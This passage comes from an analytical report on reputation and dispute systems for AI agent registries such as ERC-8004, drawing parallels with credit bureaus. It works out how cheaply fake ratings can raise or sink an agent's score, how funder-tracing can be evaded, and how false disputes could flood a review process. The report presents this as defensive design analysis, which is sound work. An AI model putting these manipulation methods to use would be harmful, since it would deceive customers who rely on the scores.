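Of the 585 flagged agents, 495 (about 85%) are honest. The flag is still informative, because a flagged agent is about 15 times as likely to be bad as an average one, but a customer who assumes a flagged agent is bad will usually be wrong. TransUnion's terrorist-list alerts were an extreme case. Hardly any car buyers are on the list, so nearly every alert had to be false.

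The result depends heavily on how common bad agents are. If 10% were bad, only a third of the flagged agents would be honest. If 1% were bad, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would help, but just over half of the flagged agents would still be honest. Keeping the 5% rate but flagging only agents that fail a second, equally accurate check would cut the honest share to about 23%, as long as the two checks' mistakes were unrelated. But two models reading the same incomplete log would probably make many of the same mistakes.

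The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after an agent is flagged. If someone reviews the agent's recent jobs, 495 honest operators lose a little time. If the agent is barred from the market, the registry shuts out more than five honest agents for every bad one. The paper on delegation proposes canceling an agent's permissions along a whole chain when its score drops. This should therefore be reserved for cases where the possible damage is large, and the cancellation should lapse unless a second check confirms the problem.

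### Evidence for entries, audits for registries

The work of Chen and colleagues suggests that an entry should come with the full record of the job, not just its output. The importer's contract may be secret, so the registry could store a fingerprint of that record and let reviewers see the record itself under a duty of confidentiality. Even then, the evidence often won't settle who was at fault, so the entry should be able to leave the question open.

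Agents are easier to audit than borrowers. Only 3.9% of the people the FTC's researchers invited took part, according to Turner and colleagues, whereas an auditor can draw a random sample of agents without asking for volunteers. An auditor can also have a human expert check an old translation, or recalculate a score from the raw entries. A sample the size of the FTC's would measure a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The auditor would need to include many agents with low scores and short files, as the FTC's researchers did with low-scoring borrowers, because the worst errors may not show up in the average agent's record.

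A registry that takes errors seriously would have to meet these requirements:

1. Each entry links to evidence that lets an outsider check it: the request, what each agent in the chain received and produced, and who or what judged the result and how. If the evidence doesn't settle who caused a failure, the entry leaves the cause open and doesn't lower any one agent's score as if it were proven. To test this, collect natural failures from trial chains and have several experts study them. Give reviewers only the evidence attached to the entries. The registry passes if at least 95% of the entries that name a culprit agree with the reviewers, and if it has left open the cases on which the experts are split.
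2. An auditor whom the registry doesn't choose regularly checks a random sample of entries and recalculates the scores. The auditor publishes the error rate per entry, the share of agents whose errors would change a customer's decision, and the share of flagged agents that turn out to be honest, with the numerator and denominator of each. To test this, give the auditor a copy of the registry with a known number of false entries and a scoring program that uses a fixed date. The audit passes if its estimate of the false entries is within its stated margin of error and it catches the wrong scores.

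## How easily can a reputation be faked?

The raters in the last section meant well, but an operator can also rate its own agent. The ERC-8004 registry stops an owner's wallet from rating the owner's own agent, but it cannot identify who holds any other wallet. The translation agent's operator could open twenty more wallets and post a score of 100 from each. Xiong and colleagues measured how much this costs and how often it seems to happen, using every registration and feedback entry on three blockchains from the launch of each registry to 13 May 2026.

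| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Wallets that gave feedback | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Some of these numbers look odd even before any analysis. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 wallets wrote all the feedback, an average of 387 entries each. On Base, 11,800 agents, or 41% of those with feedback, had no link to a registration file and so listed no services. It is hard to see how customers found these agents, let alone judged their work.

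### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues argue that a score can guide a decision only if its entries measure the same thing on the same scale, no one can move it at will with a few false entries, each entry reflects a real dealing that can be checked, and faking costs more than it brings in. They found that the registry met none of these conditions.

Feedback scores are hard to compare because raters use different scales. On Base, 764 entries had values above 100, and 730 of them were revenue figures. All 2,946 entries tagged "trade" were zeros, and all 957 tagged "miner-vouch" were ones. Averaging each tag separately doesn't solve the problem, because raters use the same tag in different ways. Of the 19 entries tagged "review" on Ethereum, the median was 4 and a quarter were 86 or higher, so some raters were apparently scoring out of 5 and others out of 100. Among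 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two blockchains were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

The registry accepts values up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, and returns a plain average. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 entries averaging 99.9, and a single entry of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Software that ignores values outside 0 to 100, as Quicknode's does, blocks this attack, so an attacker needs several false ratings instead of one.

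Between 98.7% and 100% of entries on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Xiong and colleagues also checked whether raters had paid but not attached proof. On Base, only 6.2% of raters had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar transfer that x402 uses. The rest may still be honest, since a monitoring service can test whether an agent responds without buying anything, and some agents work for free. But a relying party can't tell honest raters like these from people who made their ratings up.

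Posting an entry costs only the blockchain's transaction fee, which had a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. One rating of 100 was enough to lift the median agent's average past 90, so these are also the median costs of faking a trusted score. On Base, the median agent that had received any traceable payments had taken in about 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of the attack. Seventy cents is still hardly worth stealing, so the fakery seen so far may not show what attackers will do when agents handle large sums. The market is also growing quickly. *AgentValve* puts the number of registered agents at over 550,000 by October 2026.

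### How many false ratings does it take?

Suppose software limits every rating to between 0 and 100. An agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and its operator wants an average of *t*. The number of false 100s they need is

*k = n × (t − m) ÷ (100 − t)*, rounded up.

An agent with 20 ratings averaging 80 would need 20 false ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, since (1,600 + 2,000) ÷ 40 = 90. The fees for those 20 ratings come to $1.10 on Ethereum and about five cents on Base. An agent with 500 ratings and the same average would need 500 false ones, which would cost $1.35 on Base. Most real agents would need far fewer: between 68% and 88%, depending on the blockchain, could pass 90 with five or fewer, mainly because they have so few real ratings.

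A good score is much easier to lower than to raise. Three ratings of zero would lower the same agent's average from 80 to just under 70, because a zero is 80 points below the average and a 100 is only 20 points above it. A competitor with three wallets could therefore do the translation agent more harm than its operator could repair with ten.

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with the median (the middle value) or with an average that leaves out the extremes. The table shows how false ratings of 100 affect the score of the agent with 20 real ratings, assuming ten of those are 75 and ten are 85. The last column counts all the false ratings as one, assuming the registry knows they come from the same person.

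| False ratings of 100 | Average | Median | Average if one person counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 84 | 85 | 81 |
| 19 | 89.7 | 85 | 81 |
| 20 | 90 | 92.5 | 81 |
| 21 | 90.2 | 100 | 81 |

The median stays at 85 as long as real ratings outnumber false ones. Once the false ratings outnumber the real ones, the median rises to a perfect score. A median is a good defence against a few extreme values, but anyone who can open 19 wallets can open 21. Limiting each wallet to one rating doesn't help, for the same reason. The limit has to apply to whoever controls the wallets, so the registry needs some way of finding out who that is.

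### What shared funding proves

A new wallet can't post anything until somebody sends it currency for fees, so every wallet has a first funder. Xiong and colleagues traced the raters' wallets back through these first payments. If A funded B and B funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They joined groups across blockchains when the same funder appeared on more than one blockchain. They treated smart contracts (programs that hold and send money) as shared infrastructure and left them out as funders. Then they removed the feedback of every rater in a group.

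| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Across the three blockchains, 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents, or 82%, had nothing left.

A shared funder alone is weak evidence of coordination. People who buy digital currency from an exchange usually receive it from one of a few payout wallets, so thousands of strangers can have the same first funder. Excluding smart contracts would generally not remove these payout wallets, and Xiong and colleagues describe no separate step for excluding them. A company that opens and funds wallets for its customers would also look like one person with many wallets. The study calls its groups "candidate" campaigns, but the introduction to *AgentValve* repeats the figures without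 that word.

The groups' behavior is better evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder was behind 20 raters who wrote 21,863 entries about 312 agents, about three quarters of all the feedback there. Of those entries, 73% gave a score of 70. This makes it doubtful that the raters are 20 independent customers, whether or not the funder was an exchange. On Base, 80 wallets each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never active again. But those 80 wallets account for less than 1% of the feedback on Base, so they don't show that the other flagged entries were coordinated. The method can also miss groups like this one. A smart contract had funded all 80 wallets, and the researchers linked them only by tracing who operated the contract. An attacker who withdrew money from several exchanges would be even harder to find.

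Coordinated ratings are not always false or flattering. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, removing the flagged feedback lowered the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. An operator promoting their own agents would be unlikely to rate them 70, so the group of 20 may be an automated rating service or somebody trying to make the registry look busy. Ethereum has the clearest signs of inflation. Of the rated agents there with a valid registration file and a listed service, 81% had flagged feedback. Among those that also had unflagged feedback, removing the flagged feedback lowered the typical score by almost 16 points.

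It would then be more sensible to count a group as one rater than to delete it. An agent that only one group has rated would keep a thin file with a single opinion, which fairly reflects what anyone knows about it. The drawback is that honest strangers who use the same exchange would also count as one rater unless they could show that they are different people. They could do that without giving their names by using the certified pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick proposed to discourage people from abandoning their identities.

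A registry should also avoid penalizing an agent for suspicious praise. RNWY, a website that scores agents, labels some of them "Coordinated reviews detected" and is building a tool for disowning ratings, because agents can receive unsolicited fake reviews. If such a label drove customers away, a competitor could harm an agent by buying it twenty perfect ratings for five cents.

### What other measurements found

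Two other studies of the registry on Ethereum did not try to identify who was behind each wallet. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) examined the first 10,000 agents, up to 9 April. Only 628 had any feedback, and 65.8% of it came from a single wallet. Whether or not that wallet's feedback was honest, it would dominate any plain average.

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* covers all agents registered on Ethereum up to 9 June and finds that 95% had no raters. Of the 1,652 that had at least one, 1,473 had exactly one, and only 35 had more than four. A reader replied that agents may do a lot of business that never reaches the blockchain, and the author answered that Ethereum's high fees also keep activity off the record there. Both points seem right, and the true amount of agent activity could be much larger. But a relying party can only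 use what is on record, which for about nine in ten rated agents is feedback from a single wallet.

The three studies agree that feedback is scarce and comes from few sources. Only the estimate of how much of the feedback is coordinated depends on the funding method.

### Does proof of payment help?

One defence is to accept ratings only from wallets that have paid the agent. Raters can already attach a proof of payment in ERC-8004, but the registry doesn't check it. On Base, 770 entries had a proof attached, and flagged raters had written 713 of them (92.6%), the same share as among entries with no evidence.

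Proofs of payment are hard to check. Xiong and colleagues suggest looking up whether the money reached the agent's registered wallet before the rating appeared. But 668 of the 669 entries on Base with an x402 payment reference led to the same account, which belonged to an escrow service. The service later sent the money to addresses that didn't match any wallet that agents had registered. This check would therefore have rejected nearly all of these payments, genuine or not, so the registry would also need the escrow service's records.

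Even a perfect payment check proves only that money moved. An operator can buy from their own agent with a second wallet and get the money back, losing only the fees they can't recover. Suppose a marketplace keeps 5% of every sale, and customers trust an agent with $2,000 once it has $20,000 of paid work behind it. Faking that history costs $1,000, so stealing the $2,000 leaves a $1,000 profit. Faking would stop being profitable if customers trusted an agent with no more than the fees it had paid, here $1,000. Raising the fee to 10% would also work, but honest agents would pay it too.

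The size of the payment behind a rating also matters. If any payment qualifies, a false rater can spend just one cent. If larger payments count for more, big spenders look trustworthy, as the trade news site CryptoSlate points out. Requiring proof of payment makes mass fakery more expensive and rules out raters who never dealt with the agent, but it can't detect a real customer whom the operator has bribed.

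### Giving more weight to trusted raters

Search engines face a similar problem, because anybody can create thousands of web pages that link to each other. One answer is to give more weight to links from pages that other important pages link to. A registry could weight ratings the same way, but the results would depend heavily on which raters it trusts at the start.

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric scoring rule can withstand Sybil attacks. A rule is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on the accounts' names. An attacker can defeat any such rule by copying the whole registry, creating a fake twin of every agent and rater and repeating every rating among the twins. The twins' ratings have the same pattern as the originals', so the best agent's twin scores as high as the best agent. Copying every feedback entry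 on Base would cost about $330 in fees, plus the cost of registering the twins.

Some asymmetric rules withstand these attacks because they treat particular accounts as special. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, describes one designed for file-sharing networks, where people were spreading fake files. It works as if a visitor wandered from account to account by following good ratings, occasionally returning to one of a few accounts the designers trusted from the start. An account's trust is the share of time the visitor spends there.

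Suppose the visitor follows a rating 85% of the time and returns to a trusted account 15% of the time. Honest raters mistakenly give 1% of their praise to a group of fake accounts, which praise only each other. The group's share of all trust, *s*, then settles where

*s = 0.85 × (s + 0.01 × (1 − s))*

which gives about 5.4%. The result is the same whether the group has 10 accounts or 10,000. If the visitor returned to a random account instead of a trusted one, the rule would be symmetric, and 10,000 fakes among 100 real accounts would hold 99% of the trust without fooling a single honest rater. The trusted starting points do nearly all the work, but they don't make honest raters more careful. If 5% of honest praise went to the fakes, their share would rise to 22%.

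Somebody has to choose the starting accounts, and an honest newcomer gets no trust until someone connected to those accounts gives it a good rating. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues found that EigenTrust did well against three kinds of attack but poorly against one that combined two kinds of malicious account. In such an attack, one group could earn trust through honest work and then use it to give the other group good ratings.

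*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) adapts the idea to AI agents. It measures trust by subject, so a good reputation in finance carries little weight in medicine. A paid job counts three times as much as an ordinary one, and a job whose content nobody can inspect counts 0.3 times as much, so it takes about ten such jobs to match one paid job. Seliuchenko tested this on 50 agents and ten search queries, measuring the share of the top five results for each query that came from the right field. The most damaging attack, in which two fake medical agents repeatedly called real ones, lowered that share from 78% to 74%.

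Ten queries give only 50 results, so a difference of four percentage points is two results. The measure also misses most of what a customer would worry about, because it counts any agent in the right field as correct, including a fraudulent medical agent returned for a medical question. The figure rose to 80% when five finance agents formed a ring to praise each other. Seliuchenko also reports that the malicious agents ranked in the bottom 30%, which is better evidence, but acknowledges that the experiment is small.

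Methods that follow links between accounts also need enough links. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that several of them assume honest accounts are well connected to each other and have few links to fake ones. Most rated agents on Ethereum have only one rater, so these methods have few links to follow there so far.

### Limiting how much trust can reach a stranger

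Cheng and Friedman's result concerns a single score that everyone sees. A customer can instead measure trust outward from its own account, which no attacker can copy. But *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) shows that under some of these personal scoring rules, an attacker can create thousands of fake accounts that each score nearly as high as its own. Although no fake can score higher than the attacker, together they can take far more than the attacker could with one account.

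*AgentValve* deals with this by treating trust as a limited sum of money. Suppose two honest agents each trust a fraudster with up to $10. A payment from any honest agent to the fraudster, or to the fraudster's fake accounts, must pass through one of these two links and ties up part of its limit until the customer reports back. Honest agents can therefore have at most $20 at risk at once, however many fake accounts there are. A good report frees the money for the next payment, and a bad one permanently removes it from the limit. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit, and a typical payment cost 4 to 21 cents to approve.

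The protection depends on customers noticing that something went wrong. If the importer never learns that its contract was badly translated, its good report frees the limit, and the agent can do the same to the next customer. The system also needs a set of honest starting accounts, called TrustRoots, and new sellers pay a fee to one of them for their first link. A malicious buyer could post bad reports to use up honest agents' limits. *AgentValve* makes the buyer first spend real money with honest sellers, and caps the damage in proportion to what the buyer has spent.

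### Deposits for raters

Xiong and colleagues recommend that influence over a score should cost more as the score controls more money. One way is to have raters put down a stake that they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating. Suppose an operator could steal $2,000 with the help of 21 false ratings, each with a one in four chance of being successfully disputed. Each rater would then need a stake of about $380 to make the theft unprofitable. A stake that large would also deter honest raters, such as an importer who paid a few dollars for a translation.

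Stakes would also discourage negative ratings more than positive ones. An agent has reason to dispute a bad rating but not a falsely good one, so an honest rater who reports a bad translation takes most of the risk. Stakes make more sense for companies whose business is rating many agents, because they can spread the cost over thousands of ratings and would lose more if they were caught committing fraud.

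### Why a credit file is harder to fake

People fake credit histories too. In the United States, a cardholder can add another person to an account as an authorised user, who may use the card but doesn't owe the debt. The account's history then usually appears in that person's credit file. This is meant for spouses and children, but brokers sell places on strangers' old accounts with good payment records, often for hundreds of dollars. In 2007 FICO announced that its next model would ignore authorised users. It later decided to keep counting them and try to filter out those who had bought their places, because ignoring everyone would have hurt people whose only credit history was on a spouse's card. A rule against shared funding can similarly hurt honest strangers who use the same exchange.

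Renting works because the cardholder risks little. The buyer typically never receives a card, so they can't spend on the account. Under *AgentValve*, by contrast, an agent that vouches for a fraudster loses part of its own limited trust, which gives it a reason to be careful.

Renting one good account for $300 costs as much as posting more than 100,000 ratings on Base, and inventing accounts in bulk is even harder. Only furnishers can add entries to a credit file, and bureaus vet them. Most furnishers need the bureau's reports for their own lending, so a lender caught inventing accounts has a lot to lose. A good entry also normally reflects a real debt that the borrower repaid over months or years. Fraudsters do build files for people who don't exist, but they generally have to open real accounts and repay them for a while before a lender will trust them with much.

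These safeguards come from limiting who may report, not from how scores are calculated. An agent registry could get some of the same protection by giving most weight to a smaller group of known raters, such as testing companies and marketplaces that handle payments, while leaving the record open to everyone else. One dishonest company in the group could still do a lot of damage, as Asset Acceptance did with old debts, but the registry would know which company to remove.

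A registry that wants its scores to survive an attack would have to meet these requirements:

1. Faking a score costs more than an agent with that score could steal. To test this, decide how much money customers may entrust to an agent with a given score, and give outside testers that amount to spend. Let them open as many wallets as they like, buy from their own agents and bribe raters. The registry passes if they can't lift a new trial agent to that score, or push an honest trial agent below it, before the money runs out.
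2. Limits on influence apply to the person or company behind the raters, and each score shows how many separate people or companies it rests on. To test this, have 50 volunteers fund their wallets from the same exchange and verify that they are different people, and have one tester fund 50 wallets from many different sources. The registry passes if it counts the volunteers as 50 raters and the tester as no more than one.

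## What makes a dispute process correct errors?

Some false entries will get past any defence against fake ratings, and honest raters will make mistakes. The people these entries harm need a way to get them corrected. Credit bureaus have run such a process for more than fifty years, but it often confirms wrong entries as accurate and attracts many unfounded claims. AI agents could make both problems worse, because software can file and answer claims at almost no cost.

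### From a letter to a code

Suppose the borrower whose bank reported a late card payment actually paid on time, but the bank credited the payment to someone else's account. The borrower writes to the credit bureau and encloses a statement showing when the money left their account.

A worker or a program at the bureau reads the letter and picks a code from a fixed list, such as the code for "this account is not mine" or the one for a wrong payment status. The bureau sends the code to the bank, perhaps with a line of text, through a system called e-OSCAR. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the bureau must do this within five business days and pass on all the relevant information it received. A 2012 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) study of the industry found that the bureaus sent about 85% of disputed accounts to the companies that had reported them and settled the rest themselves.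 The bureaus generally did not forward the documents that people had enclosed, though e-OSCAR has since added a way to attach them.

The bank looks up the account and confirms the entry, changes it or tells the bureau to delete it. The bureau usually has 30 days to finish, or 45 if the borrower sends more information during that time. It may stop early if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous. If the bank doesn't answer in time or can't verify the entry, the bureau must correct or delete it. A borrower who loses may add a statement of up to 100 words to the file, complain to the bank directly, or sue.

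In this example, the bank made the mistake in its own books, so its computer still shows the payment as late. The bank confirms the entry, and the borrower's statement changes nothing unless somebody at the bank reads it and looks for the missing payment.

### Why the source often confirms its own error

Asking the furnisher works well for errors that arose after the data left its computers, such as a fault in the monthly file. It works badly when the furnisher's own records are wrong, and it can also fail when the bureau has put a correct debt in the wrong person's file. If a K. Smith at 111 First St. owes a lender money, the lender may well confirm the debt even though the bureau has put it in the file of another K. Smith at that address.

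Suppose, using invented numbers, that people dispute 1,000 entries, half of them wrong, and that 400 of the 500 wrong entries match the furnishers' own records. The furnishers confirm those 400, along with 475 of the 500 correct entries. Of the 875 confirmed entries, 46% are wrong, so confirmation lowers the chance of an error only from 50% to 46%. Any check that consults the same records twice has this weakness.

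The news organisation ProPublica followed one such case. The credit report of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband, and her score fell by about 85 points. She disputed it twice with the three bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three replied that they had verified the debt as hers, without addressing the documents she had sent. Yet the loan's account manager had written to her that she wasn't responsible for it. The furnisher apparently had the correct information in its records, but the bureaus' checks did not find it. She sued all three in January 2026.

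The bureaus' reports suggest that they rarely trace errors to the source. When the CFPB forwards a complaint from someone who has already disputed an entry, the bureau must review whether it met its legal duties in the first investigation. It also reports whether that investigation found a furnisher error. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) shows that only Equifax recorded any such errors between January 2024 and June 2025. The CFPB sent the three bureaus over 4.6 million complaints in that period, and about 52% came from people who said they had already disputed the entry. It is hard to believe that furnishers made no mistakes in the cases that Experian and TransUnion handled.

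### Thirty-two seconds per item

In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items, according to ProPublica. If each worked 2,000 hours that year, they had an average of about 32 seconds per item.

With an average of 32 seconds per item, workers at TransUnion could not have read the evidence on every item with any care. They did not necessarily spend 32 seconds on each dispute, though, because software handles much of the work, one letter can cover several items, and the furnishers' staff do most of the checking. If software dealt with nine items in ten, the workers would have had more than five minutes for each of the others. TransUnion also told ProPublica that it has since added staff, but did not say how many.

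In a dispute review, checking evidence apart from the furnisher's records matters more than speed. Automation isn't necessarily a problem, since a program that compared the borrower's bank statement with the disputed entry could do better than a hurried worker who only picks a code.

### The opposite problem: 6.6 million complaints

People who are unhappy with a bureau's answer can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and requires a reply. The number of complaints has grown very quickly, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026):

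| Year | Complaints about all financial products |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

In 2025, 88% of the complaints were about credit or consumer reporting. The CFPB partly blames credit-repair firms, which charge customers to challenge bad entries on their reports, and social media personalities who encourage followers to complain. It also argues that large language models and AI agents help "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and baseless complaints, though it doesn't estimate how many complaints AI tools wrote.

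Under the current rules, credit bureaus must delete an entry if the furnisher doesn't verify it in time. This gives someone with an accurate negative entry an incentive to dispute it repeatedly, in the hope that the furnisher eventually fails to answer.

The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, rejects the CFPB's explanation. It notes that companies flagged only about 3% of credit reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from an unauthorised third party, and argues that errors alone could explain the number of complaints. If one consumer in five has an error, as the Federal Trade Commission found, more than 40 million people have a reason to complain, and a small rise in the share who do would greatly increase the number of complaints. The CFPB's form also lets people complain about up to four companies at once, so 5.8 million complaints could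 come from fewer than two million people.

The 2025 figures give each side some support. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints as suspected fraud and 63,200 as the work of unauthorised third parties, together about 9% of the complaints they received. But one bureau, which the CFPB doesn't name, made over 90% of the fraud returns, so the increase may partly reflect that company's policy. Companies reported giving non-monetary relief, such as correcting a report, in 40% of credit reporting complaints. That seems high if most of the complaints were baseless, but a company may also delete an accurate entry to save itself trouble, and relief rates at two bureaus fell steeply in 2025 as federal enforcement weakened.

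The advocates' argument explains why there could be millions of honest complaints, but not why the total doubled two years in a row, since nothing suggests that errors doubled too. It seems more likely that complaining became easier, for honest and dishonest people alike. Checking a random sample of complaints against the original loan records would settle much of the disagreement, but neither side cites such a study.

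### How defences against floods hurt honest people

In February 2026 the CFPB put warning pages in front of its complaint form, telling people to dispute an entry with the credit bureau first and wait 45 days. It has since required people who open online accounts to verify an email address and a mobile phone number, according to a CFPB statement. It is also considering letting credit bureaus return complaints from people who didn't dispute the entry with them first. The bureaus' trade association also asked for limits on the number of complaints from one internet address or phone number.

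The National Consumer Law Center objects that 46% of very low-income households have no home broadband and may have to complain from a library or a shelter, where many people share one internet address. Several adults in a household may also share a phone. Someone whose file contains a stranger's accounts may need to dispute dozens of entries, which a program that counts complaints could easily flag as abuse. In 2025, nearly 16,000 people used the category on the CFPB's complaint form for difficulty submitting a dispute, and they could hardly prove that they had submitted one.

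Sheppard ran into a similar filter. In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail and enclosed the account manager's letter. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request had come from her.

Requiring consumers to dispute with the bureau first also depends on agreement about who has done so. About 90% of complainants told the CFPB that they had already disputed the entry. In mid-2025, Equifax confirmed this for about 37% of complaints and TransUnion for about 30%, while Experian's figure was higher than the share consumers reported. The three bureaus' customers are unlikely to differ this much, so their records or definitions probably differ. An agent registry could avoid this disagreement by giving every claimant a signed receipt showing the date and the disputed entry.

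### Agents can file and answer for almost nothing

Suppose a competitor uses three wallets to give the translation agent three ratings of zero. The agent's operator could program it to dispute every rating below 100, including the honest ones, and to write a new, persuasive letter each time. The competitor's agent could reply just as fluently. A process that relied on one side's patience or the quality of the writing would reveal little about who was right.

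ERC-8004 leaves such a dispute undecided because the competitor has no reason to revoke its ratings and the operator can only respond to them. An older draft of ERC-8004 includes a function that counts the responses to an entry, but a program that retrieves only the average rating would miss any objections.

Revoking and responding cost a poor but honest operator very little, but they also do very little to help them. They don't stop a flood of false claims. Since anyone can respond to any entry, a dishonest agent could bury a true complaint under hundreds of replies. A rater can also offer to withdraw a bad rating in return for money. When the agent did fail, a refund in exchange for a revocation may suit both sides, but the next customer loses the warning.

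Nobody else can remove an entry when the rater is unable to, so it stays for good if the rater has lost their wallet key. Quicknode also warns that a thief with a stolen key can post ratings from the victim's wallet, and suggests that the victim publish a notice from a new address. A relying party would have to find that notice to know that the ratings were false.

### Escrow with a named evaluator

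One solution is to agree on a judge before the work starts. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for paying agents on Ethereum, proposes holding the customer's money in escrow and naming one evaluator for each job. The importer's agent would lock up the fee, and the translation agent would do the work and submit a fingerprint of it. Only the evaluator could then approve the work, releasing the payment, or reject it, returning the money to the importer. If the evaluator does neither before the job expires, anyone can trigger a refund.

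Escrow suits a poor but honest translator in one respect, because the customer's money is in place before the work begins and the translator needs no deposit. The customer can't simply take the money back once the job is under way, unless the customer is also the evaluator, which the draft allows. In that case the importer could keep both the money and a good translation by rejecting the work or by staying silent until the job expired. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can decide as it likes, and that there is no arbitration or appeal. For valuable jobs, they recommend relying on the evaluator's reputation or on a stake.

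A competitor could exploit the same weakness to damage an agent's record. If a registry counted every rejection as a failure, the competitor could hire the agent, name itself as evaluator, reject the work, get its money back and repeat. Each bad mark would cost it only transaction fees and the use of the money for a while. The entry should therefore name the evaluator, and a rejection by the customer should count for less than one by an outside evaluator. Crapis and colleagues suggest counting a completed job in the agent's favour and treating a rejection as negative or neutral, depending on the reason and on who rejected the work.

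An outside evaluator can have its own bias. In the sample code, the evaluator earns a percentage of the payment when it approves a job and nothing when it rejects one, so it has a reason to approve bad work. Paying the same fee for either decision would remove that reason.

The evaluator's rule for doubtful cases matters too. One developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion tested an evaluator that asked three AI models to check the work. Two approved it and one found too little evidence, so the evaluator rejected it. Suppose each model wrongly rejects 10% of good work and the models' mistakes are unrelated. If all three must approve, the evaluator will reject about 27% of good work, compared with about 3% if two approvals are enough. Requiring all three catches more bad work, so it may suit a large payment, but it is a harsh rule for deciding whether to put a permanent failure on someone's record.

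### Challenge windows

Another approach is to accept a result unless somebody objects within a set time. A developer on the Ethereum Magicians forum describes a system called AgentChain, in which an agent locks up a deposit and submits its result, and anyone can challenge it within 24 hours, or up to 48 when the network is busy. The two sides then compare their records of the computation at several points, find the first stretch where they disagree, and repeat the comparison within that stretch. Each round cuts the stretch to an eighth of its length, so eleven rounds are enough to narrow four billion steps down to one. A program on the blockchain repeats that step to determine which side was right. The winner collects both deposits and the customer's payment.

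This method works very well for settling disputes about exact calculations, because it needs no judge and checking a single step takes little computation, however long the whole job was. A challenger who is wrong always loses its deposit, which discourages floods of false challenges. But the method can't settle whether a translator misread a clause, because no single step in the computation shows that mistake.

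Claimants may be unable to afford the deposit or may miss the filing window. The importer learned of the mistranslated clause a month after delivery, long after a 48-hour window would have closed. Keeping payments open to challenge for a month would help the importer, but a translation agent that earns $3,000 a month would always have about $3,000 tied up. It is more sensible to close the payment after a few days and leave the record open to correction for much longer. People can likewise dispute an entry in a credit file for as long as it stays there. Developers in the *ERC-8183* discussion are considering a similar arrangement, in which a customer could file a later claim under a companion proposal, ERC-8210, and use the evaluator's stored verdict as evidence.

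### When does a bond separate honest claims from false ones?

Work that no program can check needs reviewers. Another developer on the forum has built AgentBond, in which agents deposit money before accepting work. If a customer complains, three reviewers compare the original request, the agent's program and its output, and any two of them can decide the case. If the agent loses, the customer is compensated from the deposit. In the *ERC-8183* discussion, the developer offers this as a remedy for evaluators whose decisions are final.

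A system could also ask the claimant for a bond, which the claimant gets back only by winning. Suppose correcting an entry is worth V to the claimant, who wins with probability w. Filing is worthwhile, ignoring other costs, as long as

*w × V > (1 − w) × B*

where B is the bond. The largest bond worth risking is therefore V × w ÷ (1 − w). The table shows what this means if removing a bad rating is worth $10, whether the rating is false or true.

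| How often reviewers decide correctly | Largest bond an honest claimant would risk | Largest bond a dishonest claimant would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $90.00 | $1.11 |
| 80% | $40.00 | $2.50 |
| 60% | $15.00 | $6.67 |
| 50% | $10.00 | $10.00 |

If a successful dispute is worth $10 and reviewers are right 90% of the time, any bond between $1.11 and $90 deters false claims but not honest ones. No bond can do this if reviewers are only guessing. Even with good reviewers, a $5 bond stops an honest operator who has only $3, and it may be too small to deter a rich cheat. If removing a true complaint protects $2,000 of future income, even a 10% chance of success is worth risking up to $222.

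The rater should not have to match the claimant's bond. Honest raters would probably withdraw rather than risk $40, and agents with money could then clear their records by disputing every bad rating.

The alternative to a bond is to make claims free but limit how many each person or company can have open at once. Suppose a registry can review 1,000 disputes a month and receives 500 honest ones. If five operators add 9,500 false claims and the registry picks cases at random, it will review only about 50 of the honest ones. With a limit of three open claims per operator, those five can have only 15 open at a time. As with ratings, the limit has to apply to the person or company, not to each wallet. All the entries with a common cause, such as a hundred ratings by one attacker, should count as one claim, so that the worst-hit victims don't reach the limit first. The registry could then require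 a bond only from those who want to exceed the limit or who have lost several claims.

Somebody still has to pay the reviewers. If a review costs $3 and 2% of jobs lead to a dispute, a charge of six cents on every job would cover the reviews. If half of all jobs led to a dispute, the charge would be $1.50, which is a lot for a translation that costs a few dollars. Limiting false claims therefore also keeps the process cheap enough to be free for honest claimants.

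### What happens when nobody answers?

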